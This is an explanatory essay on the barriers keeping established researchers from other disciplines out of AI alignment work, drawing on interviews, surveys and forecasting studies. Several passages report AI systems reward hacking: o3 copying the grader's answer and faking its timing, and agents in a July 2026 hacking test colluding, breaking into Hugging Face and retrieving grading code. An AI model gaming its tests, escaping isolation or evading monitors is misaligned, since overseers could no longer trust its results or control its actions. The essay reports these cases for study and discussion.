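# Barriers facing established researchers outside machine learning who consider AI alignment work

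## What would alignment work ask of an established researcher from another field?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Most of it happens within machine learning, the part of computer science where programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, but people in the field say they also need help from other disciplines. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that breakthroughs will take ideas and tools from many disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Yet few mid-career and senior researchers from such disciplines move into alignment.

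### A program that passes its test and defeats its purpose

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time the routine and compare its output with a known correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3's routine searched the running test for the answer the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. The output was correct, but the user still had no fast routine, because outside the test there is no stored answer to copy.

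Researchers call this reward hacking. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that it happens because training reinforces whatever scores well, and most scores are proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a test stands in for working code. The problem also affects models other than chatbots. In a medical case that Rogero cites, researchers trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it learned to pick out scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, which an epidemiologist would recognise as confounding. The model did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

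Current models can often state what the user wanted and still cheat. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On a second task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and in 70% when the prompt said the result would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease. METR ran each wording only 20 times, and acknowledges that the Alzheimer's story may have looked contrived to the model. Across one much broader set of tasks, METR caught o3 reward hacking in just 0.7% of runs. Later models still cheat, however. Rogero's survey of 2026 includes an early set of tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time, and the July episode in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat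 on tests.

METR's staff could catch o3 cheating because they could read the code it wrote and because it described its plan openly. Supervisors may have neither advantage with a system whose work they cannot follow. METR expects it to become harder to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat, and warns that punishing every cheat a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat where the monitor cannot see. Economists have long studied how to set rules for agents who know more than the rule-maker, and the British institute's Alignment Project now funds economics professors at Yale and MIT to apply this theory to AI.

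### Alignment, safety and ethics

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind alignment to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives a standard modern definition of alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report adds that the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

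That leaves a good deal open, and Großmann thinks it leaves too much. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and almost anyone can call a bad outcome unintended after the fact. Instructions, preferences and values are different targets, and a system can satisfy one while violating another. Großmann grants that engineers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that alignment in general has no stable definition. That dispute may attract philosophers but deter mathematicians who are looking for a theorem to prove.

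AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, the evaluation of what models can do, security, and some work on governance. Its boundaries are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about AI safety. It would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, for example, but in practice most such work belongs to AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, surveillance and loss of accountability, and has its own venues and community.

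Much of the AI safety community formed around concern about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. "Existential risk" is the extreme form, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. A researcher can study reward hacking without believing that any of this is likely, but will meet many people in the field who do.

### How the field grew

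Modern alignment research began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and in 2009 started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for technical work, followed in 2018. The rationalist community is the network that grew up around LessWrong and a few related blogs. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

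A few academics took up the subject early. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to study such problems. Most of their colleagues stayed out of the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

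Money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available. Its members first focused on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and later came to see AI as one of the most serious threats to humanity. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder with ties to the movement, gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. By Transformer's count, the funder has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

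*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that these overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It draws on forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The study describes that community closely but deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it cannot show how many of today's alignment researchers belong to it. The mix of researchers has certainly changed. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" for computer science students.

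### Four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable models. They offer a newcomer large computing budgets, high pay and, often, early access to new models, though some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. Much of the companies' safety work consists of experiments on existing systems, and their hiring tests reflect that. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind for research engineers in its guide *AI safety technical research*. The test is whether the applicant can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, which many excellent economists could not do. Employees also give up some control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications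 and legal staff combed through papers, mostly for how they would look, though this is one anonymous account of one company.

Non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research promise both speed and something closer to academic freedom. They are small, and most depend on donors. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists may find the work closest to their own at the Alignment Research Center, which develops theory. As of 2023 it was open to people with no research background, and looked for signs such as experience in proving theorems or formalising vague concepts. Non-profits also run most of the training. The best-known programme, MATS, is aimed at early-career researchers rather than full professors. It matches them with mentors, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years.

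Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London and its US counterpart within the standards agency NIST, test models and advise officials. A NIST page on cheating in evaluations illustrates the work, describing, for instance, how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. These institutes give researchers a hearing in government. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute has done a great deal to sharpen the British government's discussion of AI risk, and calls it a favourite job to date. Irving was already an AI researcher, so this is little evidence of how a biologist or a philosopher would fare there.

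Universities let researchers choose their subject and share it with students, but they cannot match AI companies' equipment. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Krueger says that, to some academics, work without access to the leading models "feels" less relevant. However, a mid-career or senior researcher established in a field other than machine learning usually has a university post already and can begin alignment work without resigning from it. 80,000 Hours points out that a lot of useful academic work is not labelled as safety research, so some people may be closer to the field than they realise.

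### What a senior academic puts at stake

80,000 Hours reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into alignment work from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but much of its advice suits people early in their careers. For example, one of its tests for theoretical work is whether the reader could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A mathematics professor already knows the answer and has other factors to consider.

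The most obvious thing a researcher might give up is tenure, or its equivalent outside North America. A university can end a tenured post only for serious cause or in a financial emergency, but someone who resigns one has no right to get it back. A publication record is harder to lose, but it counts for less in another field because its value depends on readers who know which journals in the home field are difficult to get into. Grants usually fund a particular project and the salaries of the people who work on it, and the funder may not agree to a change of subject. A doctoral student three years into a thesis on condensed matter cannot simply follow a supervisor into AI, and will soon need a reference from someone whom other physicists still take seriously.

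All of these depend on reputation among peers, who referee the papers, award the prizes and decide whom to invite. Reputation takes perhaps twenty years to build and fades when a researcher is away from the field. Economists would call such assets specific, meaning that they are worth much more in one use than in any other. A 25-year-old who tries alignment for two years and gives up has lost two years, but a 50-year-old who does the same may also have let a laboratory close.

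Not every move puts all of this at risk. Short of resigning, a professor can write one paper with a machine learning colleague, spend a sabbatical year at an institute, or move half of a research group to the new subject.

### The steps of the decision

Whatever the size of the move, the decision has roughly the same parts:

1. Take the problem seriously enough to spend time on it. This need not mean a belief that extinction is likely, but it does mean thinking the questions are real ones.
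2. Learn the literature, part of which appeared on forums and never went through peer review.
3. Find a question that the researcher's own expertise can help to answer.
4. Obtain resources. Depending on the question these may be money, computing power, access to models, collaborators or simply time free from teaching.
5. Have the work recognised, whether by alignment researchers, by the home field or by both.
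6. Be able to return if the work goes badly or the money stops.

An obstacle at any one of these six steps can stop a move. If, for illustration, a researcher has an 80% chance of getting past each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting past all six is about 26% (0.8⁶). Removing one obstacle completely raises it only to 33%. Real steps are not independent, since a colleague who can explain the literature can probably also suggest a question. People also don't take the steps strictly in order, and someone who sees no way back at step six may never start reading at step two.

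This also makes the obstacles hard to study. People who dismiss the problem at the outset never learn whether they could have found funding, so their answers provide no evidence about funding. Studying people already in the field leaves out everyone whom an obstacle stopped.

How hard each step is depends on the person. A number theorist may need little beyond time and a good question, while a cognitive scientist who wants to run experiments on the newest models needs permission and a budget. A tenured researcher can try the work for a few years at modest risk, while a colleague of the same age on a fixed-term contract takes a greater risk but also has less to give up. 80,000 Hours finds that the jobs are mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so a physicist in Warsaw or São Paulo who wants one may have to think about a visa first.

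## What reasons do researchers give for staying out?

Hardly anyone has asked established economists, physicists or philosophers why they do not work on alignment. Most people who have been asked such questions are machine learning researchers, many of them still students. Their answers are the best direct evidence available, but applying them to senior researchers from other fields requires inference.

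### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates paid them and didn't mention AI safety in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people emailed replied, and that the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. Thirty-eight of the 97 were doctoral students and only three were full professors.

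Gates began the interviews with the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in fifty years, then asked when, if ever, AI would be capable enough to run a company. Next, Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates also asked many interviewees, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment.

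Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, while 76% had heard of AI safety. Familiarity has probably grown since. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 47% of 111 AI experts knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", which requires more than having heard the term, although about 9% of the 111 worked in AI safety.

Of the 55 people who answered the question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined mostly felt that the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. In a Stanford talk, *Risks from advanced AI*, Gates (2022) added that one person had tried such work and found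 it depressing for lack of a community. Others said "I'm not in AI", even though they had submitted papers to a machine learning conference, and this reason applies more strongly to a historian or a chemist.

The figure of 13 in 55 probably overstates the interest. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had already rejected the arguments or thought that very capable AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them. If everyone who gave no answer would have declined, the share falls to 13 in 97, or 13%.

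Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to researchers' interest in alignment work. Among the 50 people who gave a view on both, about a third of those who thought the argument valid were interested in alignment research or already doing it, as were about a third of those who did not. The numbers are small, and the doubters Gates did ask may have been unusually receptive. But the results suggest that researchers can agree that a problem is real and still see no reason to work on it themselves.

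One stated reason, a lack of examples of AI misbehaviour, is weaker now than when Gates did the interviews. They ended months before ChatGPT came out, when examples from widely used systems were scarce. Researchers can now read about o3 cheating on its graphics-chip task, or about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The other reasons, such as a physicist not having a research question to work on, depend less on the state of the technology.

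### Five months later

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees again, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take some new action in their work. Both questions were yes-or-no, so the replies don't show what the actions were or whether they were related to alignment. There was also no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed.

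During the interview, all 12 had either said they weren't interested in alignment research or not answered the question. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none reported a new action. This could easily be chance, since a result like this would occur about one time in six even if interest made no difference. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people who sound interested are the ones who will act.

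### What academics responded to

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, spoke with more people, less formally. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on how one counts, at poster sessions, in group meetings and after talks. Most were with doctoral students, largely in Europe, and only a handful were with professors. The account gives his impressions and does not tally the answers.

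Listeners responded badly to talk of human extinction. They could not picture how AI would cause it and tended to suspect a bid for attention. Hobbhahn admits to reacting in much the same way to claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will wipe out civilisation. Listeners responded better to technical problems, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data or whose inner workings nobody can see. Many people also took AI safety to mean fairness or self-driving cars. Most found deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, a more plausible danger than unintended side effects.

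A concrete option close to the person's present research helped most. Hobbhahn would suggest designing the rewards to someone in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and studying what happens inside neural networks to someone who built them. A doctoral student can follow such advice by changing the topic of the next paper while keeping the same skills, supervisor and conferences. Academics knew that a bigger change might leave them unable to publish or make colleagues stop taking them seriously.

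Even this approach had modest results. Many people preferred to redescribe their existing topic to sound like AI safety. Those who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they did.

Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests that this is because their status depends on their current field, they were listening to someone much more junior, and they had seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing. The last explanation may not apply to other disciplines, since an economist, for example, has no such history with AI. Status should matter more outside machine learning, because a machine learning professor who takes up alignment can at least keep publishing at the same conferences.

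The closest evidence to testimony about outsiders is a reply to Hobbhahn from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist. Miller, who deals mostly with behavioural and biological scientists, including psychologists, anthropologists and economists, had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years. Miller writes that the brighter ones often get excited about aligning AI with human values, which many of them study, but don't know how they could contribute. When they ask whether AI safety insiders would respect their expertise and want to collaborate, Miller has to answer "Probably not", because the field treats technical knowledge of machine learning as a requirement for entry. A staff member of PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, replied that the programme was meant to address exactly this problem. Miller's evidence is second-hand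 and several years old, but it suggests that some outsiders may be willing to contribute but doubt that anyone wants them. Gates had little chance of hearing this reason from machine learning researchers.

### What interested people ask for

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022) reuses data from several surveys to look for obstacles. In one of these surveys, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, asked people in early 2021 what would help them. The 31 academics who answered were much keener than the 89 industry professionals on reading lists, overviews and project ideas. The industry group cared more about jobs, internships and fellowships.

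Academics were also less concerned about funding, which surprised the analyst. The respondents may have been thinking about how to start. A salaried professor can read for a year without a grant, and needs one only when the work requires a postdoc or a large computing budget. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether money would become an obstacle later.

An organiser of that survey commented that about half of the respondents had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. These people were already interested in the subject, so their answers cannot explain why others are not. The organiser also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* is the organiser's attempt to answer those requests one by one. Respondents who report that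 something is missing may simply not know that it exists.

### Studies that come closer to other disciplines

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, including scholars of governance and ethics. They asked what stops these researchers from running studies with human subjects, the kind of work a psychologist or sociologist might bring to the field. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Effects on the respondent's career scored only 0.93.

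That last number comes from people who have already joined the field, so it offers limited reassurance to a psychologist considering the move. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, which researchers kept out of the field by career worries would not attend. Adding a method to one's work is also a smaller step than changing fields.

Other recent work has similar gaps. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with experienced professionals who were already trying to enter the field. MATS Research talked to founders, team leads and hiring managers, who know why they turn applicants down but not why other people never apply.

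*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) surveyed about 260 people, and 69.9% of respondents said that their probability of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. These are junior researchers, and those who leave mathematics may not go into alignment. But the academics who talked to Gates and Hobbhahn in 2022 were weighing alignment against careers that they mostly expected to continue. If that expectation weakens, fewer researchers may answer "I have other priorities."

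### Why the answers can mislead

People who have moved into alignment work, or are trying to, are much easier to interview than people who never considered it, because they read the forums where organisers post surveys and have a reason to reply. Seniority makes the problem worse. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* reports that its interviewer was reluctant to contact very senior people for fear of wasting their time. A professor of fluid dynamics who read one article about AI risk and went back to work is unlikely to appear in any of this data.

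A polite refusal can also hide the real reason. Someone who says "I'm not in AI" may think the whole subject is silly, dread what colleagues would say, dislike the people in the field, or have three years left on a grant for something else. Gates could record only what people said, but longer interviews sometimes reveal more. One theoretical researcher told Bo and colleagues about avoiding human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research", a serious career worry that the survey's low average for career effects does not reflect.

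The interviewers were also advocates. Gates often argued back when researchers dismissed a risk, and told the Stanford audience that she hoped more people would take up alignment. Hobbhahn initially aimed to convince people. After an hour with a friendly enthusiast, researchers may exaggerate their interest, or say they lack the skills because they want to avoid more argument. This possible bias matters most for results that reflect well on the interviewer, such as the 51% who reported a lasting effect. It matters less for the list of obstacles, since a recruiter has good reason to find out what puts people off.

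### What people do

Arkose, a non-profit that Gates later founded, held calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered catastrophic risks and how the professionals' own expertise might apply. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and Arkose reports that 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted had replied.

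There is much less evidence of later action. In a funding appeal written after 223 calls, Arkose reported 12 replies to a form it sent six months after a call. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those are good results for one short conversation if the 12 are typical, but people who have acted are probably more likely to fill in the form. Arkose wanted to approach astrophysicists next, since many of them already use machine learning on very large datasets, but it closed for lack of funding.

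Grant applications would be a better measure than statements of interest, because writing one takes weeks. The survey reanalysis comes close, reporting that only two of 61 people who had taken an introductory course on AI safety said they would seek funding. That is still a stated plan, and most of the 61 were looking for a job, an internship or a fellowship instead. People do apply when a funder advertises widely, and the British government's Alignment Project found 60 projects worth funding. But a list of applicants has no information about people who saw the call and did not apply.

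An experiment could avoid some of these problems. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), economists asked 4,175 academic researchers which two changes to their research a hypothetical grant would make possible, randomly varying the grant from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. The study wasn't about AI, but the same method would work with senior physicists or economists. One group might be offered money for alignment research, another the same money with an expert collaborator, and a third the same money with a guaranteed return to their old research programme. Accepting a hypothetical offer commits nobody to anything, so the share who said yes would be too high in every group. The differences between groups would be more informative, and participants wouldn't have to explain, or even know, why they had stayed out of the field.

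## Do scientists outside machine learning believe in catastrophic AI risk?

Some scientists outside machine learning clearly believe in catastrophic AI risk, but nobody has counted them. Most surveys have gone to AI researchers, whose answers depend on the wording of the question. A typical AI researcher gives a 5% probability of human extinction or something about as bad when asked for a number, but only about 3% name it when asked what worries them most about AI. There is much less evidence from other disciplines, including a forecasting tournament and a September 2026 letter in which 42 mathematicians asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to treat AI as an emergency.

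### A top worry and a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had posted AI-related papers to a preprint server since 2020. Of the 99,516 people invited, about 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 completed responses. The survey ran in June and July 2024, before much of the progress that has since alarmed people.

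One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than hype (5.1%). Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and smaller shares mentioned advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment. Together, these risk and safety categories account for at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count in more than one category.

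O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. The data don't fully support that interpretation, because a respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus probably counts under "malicious use", even though such an attack could kill millions of people.

In the best-known survey on the probability of AI catastrophe, a small research group called AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

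O'Donovan and colleagues object that such a question treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how unsure they are. They also note that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy. The survey's results are also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Many respondents were therefore probably making up a number on the spot, although most chose a number above zero when they were free to write zero.

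The two surveys can both be right. If 100 researchers were all certain that AI will spread false news and all gave human extinction a 5% chance, every one of them might name misinformation when asked for their one main worry, and none would name existential risk. Asked for the probability of extinction, the same researchers would give a median of 5%, which is high enough to alarm a nuclear regulator. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 0.5% may still name it as their top worry because so many people would die.

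A third kind of survey question measures agreement with a statement. In the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts that tested familiarity with the alignment problem, 78% agreed that people doing technical work on AI should worry about catastrophic risks. Experts can agree with this without assigning the risks a particular probability, let alone changing careers. Only 21% of the same experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

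### What other disciplines think

The preprint survey reached some scientists who apply AI in other fields and some social scientists who study it. But only about one respondent in twenty had a job that involved AI slightly or not at all, and the paper doesn't report their answers separately.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, comes closer to answering this question. It brought together 80 experts, including specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risks as well as AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a year or two. The participants exchanged arguments for months and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

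Of the groups in this evidence, the superforecasters come closest to being intelligent outsiders who have studied the arguments, and they were roughly eight times less worried than the AI experts. But neither group is typical of scientists. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and a biologist who agrees to spend a summer forecasting human extinction probably differs from most other biologists.

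The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. The worried half, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical half, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other. This suggests that a good seminar on alignment will not persuade most sceptical professors, although 22 people is a very small sample.

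The sceptics' forecasting record doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But among individual forecasters, the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about extinction.

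Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular panel that includes economists. The first rounds were mostly about how fast AI would improve and spread, which economists have better tools to estimate. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of physicists, biologists, philosophers or economists how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

Official statements are a poor guide to what individual scientists believe. After the first international AI safety summit in 2023, four British academies, which together cover medicine, engineering, the natural sciences and the humanities, called for action on both immediate harms and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that the subject was respectable enough for learned societies to mention, but not how many of their fellows agreed.

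Scientists who use AI but don't build it may be surer about its risks than AI researchers are, in either direction. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. But they compared AI researchers with the British public, so their study can't test whether this holds for other scientists.

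### Four reasons for doubt

Many scientists would first point to the lack of evidence for catastrophic risk. Charts of AI progress mostly measure tasks that a computer can score. For a catastrophe to follow, the trend would have to continue and carry over to messier work, the resulting systems would have to have harmful aims, and people would have to fail to stop them. Economists and biologists have seen many exponential curves flatten. AI researchers have shared some of this doubt. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

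The best reply to skeptics is that nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe, but that does not make it small. When AI progress has surprised people recently, it has mostly been faster than expected, as with the mathematical olympiad. Engineers also prepare for failures that have never happened to a particular design. These arguments are strong on how capable AI could become, but much weaker on whether people could still stop it. People who expect very capable AI do not usually consider catastrophe their main worry. Of the preprint authors who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

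A psychologist might object to the word "superintelligence". People's scores on different mental tests correlate well enough to justify talk of general intelligence, but the same need not be true of machines. A program can beat every human at chess and be unable to do an everyday task like ordering lunch. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, "more intelligent than humans" doesn't describe any particular system, and there is no single quantity that an AI could keep increasing by improving itself.

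This is a good argument against careless talk of an intelligence explosion, but it is only partly reassuring. An AI system could do enormous damage without being better than people at everything. It might only need to be good at finding software flaws, deceiving people and working as thousands of copies at once. Uneven abilities could even increase the danger, because supervisors who see a system fail at an easy task may underestimate its other abilities.

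Others doubt the risk because they know how slowly the physical world responds. Cells take time to divide, telescopes and chip factories take years to build, and no amount of thought makes a chaotic system predictable far ahead. Institutions add further delays. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI as "normal technology", a term they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful inventions change society over decades, because organisations have to reorganise around them, and that intelligence is different from power.

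Delays of this kind affect some activities far more than others. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, while an attack on a computer network needs neither. An AI system also would not have to seize power if companies and governments, under competitive pressure, voluntarily gave it more and more control. The argument from physical limits therefore works best against scenarios in which AI kills everyone within weeks. It is weaker against a gradual loss of control, because slow institutions might also be slow to notice it.

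The fourth objection, which would stand even if catastrophe were fairly likely, is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, and suits companies that want to look both powerful and responsible. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn of existential risk from their own products, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. Krasodomski (2026), writing for the think tank Chatham House, argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that Anthropic's recent warning deserves to be taken seriously, but should not become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies.

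In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, on whether attention to existential risk from AI distracts people from its present harms. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The public can apparently worry about both. The experiments did not measure research budgets or the time of senior academics, which are more limited. A sociologist who studies biased hiring software would have to give up some other work to work on alignment.

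### Two readings of the July incidents

Both sides have had a real case to argue about since July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

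To someone already worried, this looks like instrumental convergence in practice. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but information about the scoring would help them score well, so they worked together to get it. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". A more capable group of agents, with a goal that conflicted more seriously with human interests, might do the same on a larger scale and hide it better.

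A sceptic can accept all these facts and still think the remedy is ordinary security engineering and legal liability. On this reading, it is unsurprising that agents taking a hacking test hacked. They were trying to improve their score, and METR's account contains no sign that they sought power or survival. People set up the test and failed to isolate it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

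The British Academy represents the humanities and social sciences. Its chief executive argues in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026) that a technology needs public consent. Shah mentions agents hacking into companies as one reason for public concern about AI, and recalls the British backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s. A social scientist could find the need for public consent a good reason to study AI without feeling any need to work on alignment.

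The incidents are evidence against one sceptical claim, that AI systems never pursue harmful intermediate goals outside thought experiments, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. If the behaviour is an ordinary security problem, better isolation should make it rarer even as models improve. If it comes from the way goal-directed systems work, it should return in new forms each time a developer blocks the old ones.

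### The mathematicians' letter

Mathematics is the only discipline outside machine learning where the argument has become loud and public. In June 2026 more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). A summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026) lists worries about the profession: missing credit, dependence on expensive proprietary systems, exaggerated results and mathematicians' loss of control over their research agenda.

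On 11 September, about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the discipline's Nobel Prize, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). As Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the misalignment is between the technology industry and mathematics. The signatures therefore don't show that thousands of mathematicians have taken up AI alignment.

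On 16 September, forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means "for humanity and civilisation". They said in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. They wanted the Society to publicly call the situation an emergency and to press that view on the government and the media.

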